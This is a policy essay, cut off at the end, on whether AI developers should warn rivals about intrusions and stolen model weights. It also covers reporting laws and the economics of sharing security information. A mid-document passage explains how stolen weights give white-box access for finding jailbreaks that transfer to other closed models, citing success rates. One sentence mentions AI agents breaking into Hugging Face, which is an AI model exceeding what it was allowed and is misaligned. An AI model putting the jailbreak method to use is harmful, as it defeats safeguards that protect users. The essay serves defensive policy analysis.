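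The benefit is the product of all four numbers, so halving any one of them halves it, from four points to two. The premises are no longer equal if each probability falls by the same ten points:

| Premise weakened by ten points | Risk without a warning | Risk with a warning | Benefit of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| The attacker targets B: 50% to 40% | 8% | 4.8% | 3.2 points |
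| The method works on B: 20% to 10% | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| The warning arrives in time: 50% to 40% | 10% | 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| B closes the hole: 80% to 70% | 10% | 6.5% | 3.5 points |

On these numbers, the benefit depends most on whether the method works twice, because that probability is the lowest. If attacks are so tailored that a method has only a 2% chance of working twice, a warning lowers B's risk from 1% to 0.6%, a very small benefit for the trouble A would take.

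Some premises can fail without leaving B in danger. If the attacker has no interest in B, or the method would not work there, B needs no warning. But if the warning is late or B can't use it, B is still in danger. Developers can improve both the timing of warnings and B's ability to use them. If every warning arrived in time, the risk would fall to 2%. If B closed the hole after every timely warning, but half of the warnings were still late, the risk would fall only to 5%. To get more from warnings, developers should therefore work on speed first.

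Multiplying the chance that an attack would work on a rival by the chance that a warning would arrive in time may overstate the case for warning. The calculation is reliable only if a timely warning is equally likely for every kind of attack, and the evidence suggests it isn't. Poisoned software works on many companies but spreads in minutes, while a state's spies may spend months on an attack that would work on only one.

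Suppose that half of attackers are fast and half are slow. A fast attacker's method has a 35% chance of working on B, and a warning has only a 10% chance of arriving in time. For a slow attacker, those chances are 5% and 90%. The averages are still 20% and 50%, and B's risk without a warning is still 10%. But a warning now lowers that risk only to 8.4%, because most of the attacks that would succeed happen too fast for a warning to arrive in time.

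### Google's notifications in January 2010

Google detected an attack on its corporate network in mid-December 2009. The attack came from China, and the intruders stole intellectual property. Google disclosed this on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*, adding that its investigation had found at least twenty other large companies that were targeted, in industries including finance, technology, media and chemicals. It was still notifying those companies and was also working with the US authorities.

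Google believed that one of the attackers' main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Before it threatened to leave China, it had begun notifying activists whose accounts might have been compromised, according to *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010). The most visible result of the disclosure was Google's announcement that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing the service.

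The case is strong evidence that one attacker can target many companies in the same period. Google said the other companies were attacked "similarly", which suggests that the attacker reused its methods, but it did not explain how the attacks were similar. Google used what it learned to strengthen its own systems, so the information had some defensive value.

The precedent is discouraging on timing because Google was still contacting companies about four weeks after it found the intruder. It also knew which companies to contact because the attackers had already targeted them, so some may have been learning about an old break-in. Google didn't say in its statement what the companies did with the information, and the case can't show whether the warnings prevented any thefts.

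### FireEye and SolarWinds in December 2020

On 8 December 2020 FireEye disclosed that a state-backed attacker had stolen its "red team" tools, which it used to test customers' defences by imitating real attackers. On the same day, FireEye (2020) published ways to detect the tools and a list of the software flaws that organisations should fix to make the tools less effective. There were more than 300 of these countermeasures, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Many worked with free security programs such as Snort and ClamAV, so organisations did not have to be FireEye customers to use them.

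FireEye also gave the countermeasures to partners, including the US Department of Homeland Security, which added them to its own products. CISA issued an alert that day, which DefendEdge reposted in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on the warning in Canada in its *Alert*. RSM, a consulting firm, thought FireEye probably had no legal duty to disclose anything.

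This first message was closer to a loss notice than a threat warning, because it was about what a thief might do with the stolen tools. When it went out, neither FireEye nor CISA had seen anyone misuse them. The countermeasures may have discouraged later misuse, but the tools contained no zero-days, and FireEye had already released many of them to the public. Schneier (2020), in *FireEye Hacked*, contrasts them with the hacking tools stolen from the NSA some years earlier, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The NSA's tools were probably more useful, so the difference in damage is not a fair measure of what FireEye's openness achieved.

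The threat warning came five days later, after FireEye's investigation of its own break-in exposed a much larger campaign in which the attackers had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds Orion. SolarWinds announced the tampering on 13 December, and by the next day reports had connected it to the FireEye breach, according to Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* (2020). Any organisation that used Orion could now check for the backdoor. The countermeasures of 8 December would not have revealed this way in, because they were designed to detect FireEye's tools.

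FireEye is the better precedent for warning rivals. Its chief executive described the attack as tailored to FireEye, but it turned out to have started with a product that many other organisations used, and they could act on the news at once. Those that already had an intruder could only start cleaning up. However, FireEye sold security and could hope to gain customers' trust by being open, whereas a frontier developer may have more to lose by admitting a break-in.

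### Insiders and attackers who notice

The argument for warning rivals is much weaker when the attacker is an insider. An employee who copies files does so with their existing access, which usually covers only one developer's systems. Another developer warned about Linwei Ding's copying at Google would have learned to watch for large transfers to personal accounts, which is sensible at any time.

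North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In Mandiant's cases, they went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, the same as for espionage. One operation can place people at many employers, so a developer that discovers a false identity could help its peers find others by describing the signs, such as reused documents or a shared address for company laptops.

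Warnings can also alert the attacker. If B blocks a server used against both companies, the attacker may switch to another, rush to copy what it can or destroy evidence. A may still be watching the intruder to learn how far it has got, and B's reaction could cut that short. Public disclosure carries the greatest risk. Google's 2010 post revealed its investigation to the attackers when some of their other targets may not yet have been warned.

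Some malware does more damage when the victim responds in the usual way. On 8 October 2026, a version of the Shai-Hulud worm got into Tensorlake, another software package, and looked for settings files belonging to Anthropic's Claude, among other things. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reported that the worm checks whether its stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, still work, and deletes the user's files if the victim cancels them. Security teams normally cancel stolen credentials before cleaning the machine, so a recipient that knew only about the theft could trigger the loss of its own data and evidence. A warning about this worm would have to include an instruction to remove it from the machine before cancelling the tokens.

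## Whether rival developers need to be told when weights have been stolen

A warning before a theft can help a rival keep the same intruder out. After a theft, the thief has a model to use against other people, so developer A must also decide who should receive a loss notice and whether to include developer B.

Software companies face a similar choice when someone finds a flaw in a widely used product. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, the people involved keep asking who else needs to know what, and when, until nobody else does, usually some time after a fix is available. Stolen weights have no equivalent fix, because A can't delete the thief's copy. Gekker and colleagues found that existing incident-response frameworks largely don't cover model theft, so A may also lack a list of people to call.

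The closest public example of a loss notice came from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day. It first said it had found no sign of access to their models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 24 October intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider. In November Fireworks disclosed that the accessed data included customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks had notified every affected customer, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). One of them, the software company Notion, heard about the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might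 have reached its customers' data.

Fireworks knew whom to tell because the data belonged to its customers. A frontier developer whose own weights are stolen has no equivalent list of people to warn, because the people in danger may never have dealt with it.

### Who counts as a downstream defender

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, defines a defender as someone "responsible for defending against attacks" in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. Its examples include system administrators and providers of security products. A downstream defender is a person or organisation responsible for protecting someone or something against attacks that a stolen model makes cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed.

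Who counts as a downstream defender depends on what the stolen model can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, downstream defenders include the maintainers of widely used software and the security staff of hospitals, banks and utilities. If it gives expert help with dangerous biology, they include public health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. If it can do nothing harmful that free models can't already do, there are almost no downstream defenders, however much the model cost to train.

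Peer developers easily meet the first condition, because they have networks, staff and customers to protect. They meet the second only if the stolen model helps someone attack them. A peer can therefore be a downstream defender, but not just because it builds a competing model. For many stolen models, a peer would be in much the same position as any other large technology company.

B does differ from a bank in two ways. First, B has its own weights, which the thief may want, and a stolen model with strong hacking skills could help the thief get them. Second, B sells access to models with safeguards, and the thief might use A's model to look for ways around those safeguards.

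### What a rival would do with the news

If someone steals developer A's model weights, rival developer B could be the thief's next target. B could also run services that the thief attacks with A's model, know something that helps defend against the model, and compete with A for customers. Each of these roles calls for different information, and different people at B would use it.

As the next target, B needs to know how the thief got in, and the reasons for warning it before a theft still apply afterwards. This need justifies a threat warning but not a loss notice, because B can defend against the method without knowing which model A lost.

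As an operator of services, B has a stronger claim to know about the stolen model. If the thief now has an unusually capable hacking tool, B may need to repair known weaknesses sooner and watch its systems more closely. A bank may need to do the same, but B probably has a comparable model and can use it to search its own systems for flaws. Knowing what A's model can do would help B decide how urgent that search is. A hospital without a comparable model would be in more danger and would need more help.

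A knows the stolen model best, which weakens the case for telling B because of its expertise. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it. One way would be to train the model in advance to respond distinctively to a secret input. If A told B the secret input so that B could look for the model too, more people would know which response a thief needed to remove.

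Some rivals have more useful expertise because they also rent out computers, and a thief may try to rent the hardware needed to run the stolen model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all train models and operate large clouds, so their cloud security teams could look for the stolen file on customers' machines, within the limits of their contracts and privacy rules. They would need a description of the file and perhaps the thief's known accounts. A should send these to those teams, since the people training rival models have no use for them.

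As a competitor, B could use news of the theft to win over A's customers, recruit A's staff or change its own release plans. These uses protect no one, and they give A a reason to hide the theft or to tell only B's security staff.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. As Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, someone who has developer A's weights doesn't need to jailbreak A's model, because they can retrain it until it stops refusing. But they might use A's model to prepare jailbreaks for developer B's model, which they can reach only through B's service.

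An attacker who has the weights has "white-box" access, meaning that they can inspect the model's internal calculations and measure how each change to an input affects those calculations. They can use this to search systematically for a jailbreak, and the developer has no account to suspend. If a jailbreak found on A's model transfers, meaning that it also works on B's, the theft from A would have weakened B's safeguards as well.

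*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) summarizes early studies, which found that jailbreaks prepared on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, could transfer to closed ones, and that small models could stand in for larger ones. But Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the transfer results up to then as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training.

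They then investigated why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't. They tested 20 open-weight models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on 10,329 inputs made by applying 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every input ten times. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave with the harmful request. The average of the ten scores measured the jailbreak's strength, and the highest showed whether it had succeeded at least once.

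Angell and colleagues also measured how alike the models were. They recorded which of 10,000 ordinary prompts each model represented internally as close to one another, then compared the results for all 380 ordered pairs. A jailbreak's strength against one model was a better guide to its success against another when the two models were more alike. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so a developer can't assume it is safe because its model is unusual. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

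The leading closed models plausibly resemble one another more than they resemble open-weight models, because rival developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If so, a stolen copy of one developer's model would be unusually useful for preparing attacks on another's. Outsiders can't check the resemblance by comparing the models' internal representations, because they don't have access to them.

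Research suggests that the leading closed models are harder to attack in this way, but not immune. *JailBound* (November 2026) prepared attacks on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and tried them on many other models. The average transfer rate was about 61% for one of Alibaba's newer models and 24% for one of Meta's. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were in the lowest range, with Google's Gemini models in between. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (June 2026) reported a 21% success rate in preliminary tests of attacks transferred from open-weight models to closed ones. The two papers used different attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. An attacker who could keep opening new accounts would still find a one-in-five success rate useful.

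In all of these experiments the attacks were prepared on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A theft from A therefore harms B's safeguards only to the extent that A's model is better to practise on than the best open-weight one. Nobody has published a measurement of that difference for a leading closed model. Angell and colleagues also found that attacks transfer more readily between two models when one has been trained on the other's ordinary answers. Attackers may therefore be able to make an open-weight model better to practise on by training it on B's answers, without stealing any weights.

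B couldn't do much with a notice that A's weights had been stolen. It could watch for more skilful jailbreak attempts, but it couldn't test its safeguards against attacks prepared on A's model without having that model. A could prepare attacks on a copy of its own model, test them against B's safeguards with B's permission, and tell B which ones worked. The two companies could do this at any time, whether or not a theft had occurred, and A wouldn't have to disclose one. B can also build defences that don't depend on knowing which model the attacker has. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* examines whether developers can use the transfer of jailbreaks between models for defence, since they may be able to detect a jailbreak aimed at a large model by its effect on a small one.

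Attacks developed on stolen weights may also work on a rival's models, so rival developers have a stronger case than most companies for being told about a theft. That case is modest on present evidence, but it would be much stronger if someone showed that attacks transfer easily between the leading closed models.

### When the attempt fails

Suppose an intruder reaches the servers that hold developer A's weights, but A cuts the connection before the intruder downloads any of them. Rival developer B needs a warning about the attack because the intruder may try B next, but nobody needs a notice of stolen weights, since there is no stolen model to defend against.

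A should still say how sure it is. An intruder skilled enough to reach those servers may also have tampered with the logs, and A may later find a second connection that it missed. If A's first message had gone to downstream defenders, it would then have falsely reassured them. A warning to B is less likely to mislead, because B should respond to the attack method in the same way whether or not the theft succeeded.

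### When a state keeps the model secret

A state that has stolen weights would probably not publish them. Banerjee argues that it would harm the state diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. Developers might also tighten their security, which would make a second theft harder. The state could use the model quietly for espionage, military planning or hacking, and outsiders might notice nothing unusual.

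B needs a threat warning here too, even if it arrives months after the break-in. Whether B needs a loss notice depends on how much more capable the stolen model is than anything the state could get anyway. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much money if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. The same reasoning limits the value of a loss notice. If open-weight models will match the stolen model in three months and A needs one month to confirm the theft, the notice gives defenders at most two months' warning before anyone can download an equally capable model. If the thief took a model that A had not yet released, its lead over open-weight models could be longer and the notice more useful.

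If the model is good at hacking, B could use those two months to repair its systems and isolate the servers that hold its weights. A can give B most of this benefit by saying in the threat warning that the intruder may have AI help as good as the best commercial models. B might guess that a model had been stolen, but A would not have named the model or confirmed the theft.

When a state steals a developer's model weights, the developer should first give a full notice of the loss to its own government. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out how the state is using the model, and they can judge whether wider notice would ruin an investigation, since the state could learn from a notice sent to many companies that the theft had been discovered. However, officials may prefer to keep watching while hospitals and software maintainers remain exposed. If the stolen model could cause serious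 harm, there should be a limit on how long officials can delay wider notice.

### When criminals publish the model

If criminals publish the weights, every rival will soon know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, compares the risks of stolen closed weights with those of open-weight models, but notes that the stolen weights might come without any mitigations. A company that chooses to publish a model can first test it and remove some dangerous abilities, while criminals are unlikely to do either.

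After publication, a private loss notice to B is almost worthless. Everyone needs A to state publicly whether the file is genuine and what the model can do. B still needs a threat warning, because other criminals may copy a method that has been shown to work. Publication also gives everyone white-box access to A's model, which makes this the worst case for transfer.

A notice that weights have been stolen would help a rival developer most before the weights are published, while the criminals are demanding a ransom or looking for a buyer. The rival should then receive both this notice and the warning about the attack. Companies that host files and models should be told at the same time, with enough detail to recognise the weights and block copies. They can't stop the weights from spreading altogether, but each day they delay the spread gives other defenders more time.

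The case would change again if the criminals found a buyer. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, though he is unsure that stolen weights would have that much financial value. If the criminals sold the weights quietly, downstream defenders would face a state that keeps the model secret, and developer A might know only that the criminals had stopped asking for money.

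### When an insider takes the weights to a rival

If a researcher copies developer A's weights and then joins a rival, B, A's other rivals need at most a short warning about how the researcher did it.

B itself needs something closer to a loss notice because it's a competitor. If its managers don't know about the copying, they need to find the file, stop anyone from using it and preserve the evidence. Otherwise B could unknowingly build A's secrets into its own products and face a lawsuit later. A's notice should identify the stolen model and tell B how to recognise the file, without asking B's engineers to examine the contents.

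But B may have recruited the researcher to get the weights. In that case, a notice would give B time to destroy evidence. If A has signs of this, it should go to the police or a court first and let them decide when B is told. If A isn't sure, it can have its lawyers contact B's lawyers and demand that B keep all relevant records, a common first step in trade secret disputes.

The public may be in little immediate danger if B keeps the file secure and doesn't use it. But someone else could now steal the same weights from either company, and B may not guard a file it doesn't know it has.

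### The case against telling rivals first

Being easy to notify about a theft doesn't make rival developers the people who most need to know. This is a weakness in one possible argument for telling rivals about every theft, which is that there are only a few frontier developers and their security teams can respond quickly.

A hospital attacked using a stolen model may have to turn patients away, and an attack on a utility could leave a city without power or water. Software maintainers may have the strongest claim to a warning when the model is good at finding flaws. If a maintainer repairs a flaw before the thief finds it, everyone who installs the update is protected. A hospital that hears only that someone has stolen a powerful model can install updates and disconnect old equipment, but it can't rewrite the software it depends on.

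A loss notice would help these defenders more if it came with access to the model. Hersman describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave cyber defenders controlled access to its Mythos model, as an attempt to give them an advantage. A could make a similar offer after a theft, so that maintainers could search for flaws with the same model the thief has. B needs the offer less because it has its own strong models. B could also lend those models to maintainers that A can't support, but A would have to give B at least some explanation when asking for this help.

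Private warnings won't reach everyone affected. *Multiparty CVD*, CERT/CC's guidance for flaws that affect many companies, warns that a coordinator is almost certain to miss a downstream supplier or keep some companies waiting for others to catch up. A dangerous model could affect far more organisations than a flaw in one product. The developer whose weights were stolen might start by telling maintainers and government agencies, but at some point it would have to tell the public.

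Another objection is that rivals may respond by racing. If B hears that a foreign state has A's best model, it may conclude that A's lead has gone and that caution no longer achieves much. It might then shorten its safety tests or release a model it had been holding back. There is no public case to test this on, and the same news could just as well persuade B to delay a release and improve its security. Limiting the notice to B's security staff would reduce the risk of racing but not remove it, because they may need executives to approve disruptive measures, such as cutting off the servers that hold the weights, and the same executives decide when to release models.

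A wider circle also leaks. Suppose each person who hears the news has a 1% chance of passing it on, independently of the others. If A tells five people, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If it tells 30, the chance rises to 26%:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

If 100 people know about a theft and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. From a leak, the thief could learn that the developer has discovered the theft, or possible buyers could learn that a stolen model exists. Leaks matter most while an investigation is under way, and secrecy no longer helps once criminals have published the weights.

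These objections are weaker against threat warnings, which are of little use to hospitals and can leave out the theft. They are mostly right about loss notices. A rival should be told if the stolen model could be used against it, with urgency deciding when, as it does for everyone else. It should be told earlier only if it can do something others can't, such as find the thief's rented computers or remove a published copy.

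### What reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union have rules for reporting serious AI incidents to authorities, but none of them requires a developer to tell other developers. The table shows how each rule treats stolen weights.

| Rule | When a theft of weights must be reported | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
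| New York's RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, with no need for injury | Five days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

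The American thresholds for reporting are very high. Under California's SB 53 (September 2025), a developer whose most dangerous model's weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft as such until it has led to death or injury, because only then does it count as a "critical safety incident". The law sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that doesn't seem to help when a stolen model is dangerous but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

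The RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also adopted the definition in SB 315. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that such laws should cover model theft even when nobody has been harmed. They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report.

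The EU rule comes much closer to covering thefts when they happen. The code of practice in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights as well as their transfer. A developer that signs must report even a suspected exfiltration if it is reasonably likely to have happened. The first report must give the chain of events, the model involved and any steps the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

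The code's introductory principles also recognise that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about serious risks, subject to conditions that include protecting sensitive information and complying with other EU law. This creates no duty to warn a rival. The reporting sections of the two state laws do not forbid a developer to contact its peers directly.

### Whether a government can pass the warning on

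California's emergency office and attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but not to companies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", and when deciding whether to do so, it may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". That last phrase might cover companies, but it describes a reason for sending a report, not who may receive one.

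A state could still tell a federal agency, which could then warn developers, but the warning would probably be slow and lack detail. The reporting forms under both laws cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not the attacker's methods or indicators of compromise. California will also publish yearly summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028, but these will combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security.

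Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets confidentiality rules for how the AI Office handles a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that it also lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. That information would go from government to government, so a rival developer would hear about a theft only if the receiving government could pass it on.

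Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear power to inform the public and vulnerable companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a faster system, in which a developer would quickly notify a government agency, which would coordinate containment if necessary. Such an agency could warn A's peers without naming A and send a loss notice to hospitals and utilities that A has never dealt with.

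US agencies can already issue public warnings. The September 2026 advisory on distillation, which eSecurity Planet reported, reached every American developer at once, and the NSA, CISA and FBI could describe a method of stealing weights in the same way. The attacker would see a public advisory too, so it works better for a method that defenders can block quickly than for one that investigators are still watching.

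Developers may hesitate to give the government the information it would need. Hersman reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and a version of it with safeguards, Fable 5, for more than two weeks. Hersman also reports that trust between the government and frontier developers was low. A company that reports a theft might fear similar restrictions on its other models. Toner, however, considers direct disclosure to the government well suited to national security information because it keeps sensitive details out of public view.

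The federal AI Action Plan calls for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats. *AI Integrity* objects that the centre would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop frontier models. Leaving them out would be a serious gap when the centre warns of threats, since the thief's next target may be another developer. When the notice is that weights have already been stolen, though, the plan is right to put critical infrastructure first, because hospitals and utilities are among those a stolen model could harm most.

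## Why a competitor might stay silent

When an intruder attacks a developer, the developer decides whether to warn its rivals. Sending a warning takes staff time and exposes the developer to risk, while the rivals get most of the benefit. So its managers may decide not to send one, even if they accept that warnings prevent thefts.

### What the sender could lose

A company that admits a break-in may lose customers. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, give the example of Egghead.com, an online retailer that hackers broke into in 2000. Its customers' angry reaction contributed to its later bankruptcy. Investors may react badly too. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, cite two studies in which companies' market value dropped after they announced breaches.

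Those losses followed public news, whereas a threat warning goes privately to a few people at a rival and need not mention whether the intruder took anything. The worry about such losses is much stronger for a loss notice, which is always bad news about the sender, but it still applies to a warning because a warning can leak. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after Mercor was breached, and a developer may fear that its own customers would do the same.

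A warning could give away trade secrets, since describing an intrusion may show a rival how the developer's network and monitoring work. The developer can leave these details out, but the warning then loses some of its most useful content.

Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which rival security companies share information about threats. He thinks companies have less to lose from sharing than they suppose. *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025) argues that a company's advantage comes mainly from its analysis and actions rather than from having the raw data. AI developers should find this easier to accept than security companies do, because their business doesn't depend on selling information about attackers. They need to protect their research and system designs, and a list of an attacker's addresses reveals neither.

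Leaks through a rival's sales staff are harder to guard against. A salesperson who heard about the intrusion could mention it to a bank choosing between the two companies. An agreement can restrict recipients to using the information for safety and security, as the Frontier Model Forum's does, but the company that gave the warning would struggle to prove where the bank had heard the rumour. The rival's best reason to be discreet is that it will probably have an intrusion of its own to report one day.

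There is some evidence that rivals can keep each other's secrets. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance share research with one another before publishing it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Neil Jenkins, the alliance's chief analytic officer, wrote in the CyberScoop article *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that more than 215 reports had gone through this process, and that members trusted one another not to publish first. But members usually have to keep these secrets for three days at most, while news of a break-in may embarrass a company for years.

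Lawyers also worry that a warning creates a dated record that A knew about the intruder. Customers who later sue A, or a regulator investigating it, could ask why it didn't act sooner. But A's logs and its investigators' notes contain the same dates, so staying silent doesn't remove the evidence. Gal-Or and Ghose also mention companies' fear that the public could use the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain what they tell the government, but that law doesn't cover messages between companies. A warning limited to the attacker's addresses and methods therefore adds little legal risk, though any contact between competitors raises fears of antitrust liability.

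The attacker might also learn of the warning. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre, and posted details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT/CC of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and later cut ties with the centre.

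CERT/CC served a whole industry, whereas a warning from developer A to developer B might have only five readers, but the attacker could be one of them. If the intruder who attacked A is already inside B's network, they may be reading the B security team's email. A should phone or use a channel that doesn't depend on B's office systems.

Finally, A may resent a rival that collects everyone else's warnings and never sends its own. Other companies may stop sending warnings once they notice the free-rider, even though it doesn't make any single warning harder to send. They may also blame the wrong company, because a developer that never sends a warning could be hiding intrusions, but it could also have weak monitoring or have had no serious attacks.

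### Models of sharing between competitors

Economists began to model this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging each industry to set up a centre for sharing security information. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn imagined two firms, each with one set of data to protect. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and what fraction of its security information to share. Its chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as the other firm spends and shares more. To concentrate on free-riding, Gordon and colleagues assumed that neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach.

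If someone could force both firms to share, both would be better off. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's chance of a breach is

1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of the other firm's spending that it benefits from through sharing. Suppose that a breach would cost the firm 100. Without sharing, its best choice is to spend 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If its partner's sharing is worth 3 in spending, the firm's best choice is to spend only 4. Its chance of a breach falls to 5% and its total cost to 9.

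Sharing can also leave a firm slightly less secure. In another of the paper's examples, the firm cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. It still benefits overall, because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from the added risk.

When two firms, A and B, can each choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change on its own) is for both to share nothing. Each firm would like to receive information without giving any, because when A shares more, B can spend less on its own security, which leaves A with less of B's work to benefit from.

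This result depends on B spending less after it hears from A. That is plausible for general advice, such as which security product works best. A warning of an attack in progress would more likely make B spend more, at least for a few weeks, because B would have to search its network and perhaps hire investigators. Gordon and colleagues considered this possibility unrealistic, but by their own algebra it reverses the result, so A would gain by telling B more, provided that B shared some of its work in return. Their model therefore better explains why a company would keep its security research to itself than why it would hide an attack in progress.

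As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggested charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. A firm that withheld a warning would then pay if the attacker went on to hit its rival. The scheme is hard to imagine in practice for model weights, because the group would have to find out about every theft and agree on what the stolen weights were worth. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a study of the American financial industry's sharing centre, argues that the membership rules of many such groups may lead to free-riding or to no sharing at all. It proposes an insurance option instead, which could give members a reason to contribute.

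Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. The two firms sell competing products, and decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share before they set their prices. Shared information might leak, in which case the firm would lose some of its loyal customers as well as those who switch easily between brands, while its rival would gain only the switchers. But customers have more confidence in a firm when they know that a competitor is helping it prevent breaches.

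If this boost to confidence is large enough, both firms share some of their information but never all of it, and when one shares more, it encourages the other to do the same. Surprisingly, they share more when their products are closer substitutes. Sharing makes both products more attractive, which reduces the pressure to cut prices, and that pressure matters most when customers can easily switch.

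That result suggests frontier developers have reason to share, since their models are close substitutes for many uses, but it requires customers to know about the sharing and reward it. A confidential call between two security teams about an attempt on model weights would not raise customers' confidence. If sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product, no firm shares in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, as in the earlier one. They also found that incentives to share are weaker when the cost of security rises with sales, because a firm that shares then lowers its rival's costs and makes it a tougher competitor on price.

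Researchers have kept building game-theoretic models of threat sharing. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews 12 studies, some of which add a trusted third party that collects the information and removes names. Far fewer studies test such models against real behaviour. In *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, Laube and Böhme (2017) found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, often without empirical support.

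An early survey fits the prediction that companies will stay silent. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 poll in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre. The poll doesn't show why they kept quiet, and some may have had nothing useful to pass on.

Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 424 members of a Swiss government centre for operators of critical infrastructure and analysed 262 responses in *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*. Members' willingness to share depended strongly on institutional barriers, such as unclear rules for labelling and storing what they sent. They also shared more, and more often, when they expected valuable information in return. The members were reporting their own behaviour, and many were probably not direct competitors,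 so the study is only a rough guide to what AI developers would do. It suggests that good procedures can increase sharing even if nobody's commercial interests change.

Forcing developers to share warnings looks less promising. Mermoud and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people who are forced to share security information, especially with competitors, may choose to send irrelevant or incomplete material. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) raises a similar doubt about making rival insurers share their data on cyberattacks. A law could require one developer to notify another after an attack, but it would be harder to require that the notice be useful.

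### A game with two developers

Invented numbers can illustrate when a developer would warn its rival out of self-interest. Suppose a developer would lose 1,000 if its weights were stolen. A warning that lowers the risk of theft from 10% to 6%, as in the earlier calculation, is then worth 40 to the recipient. The sender loses 15 through staff time, legal review and the risk of embarrassment. It gains 8 from making the theft less likely, because a theft from its rival would harm everyone, for instance if the thief used the stolen model for cyberattacks. Sending the warning therefore leaves the sender 7 worse off.

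If the two developers face this choice only once, the sender loses 7 by warning:

8 − 15 = −7

It therefore stays silent, even though the warning would leave the two developers better off by 33 in total:

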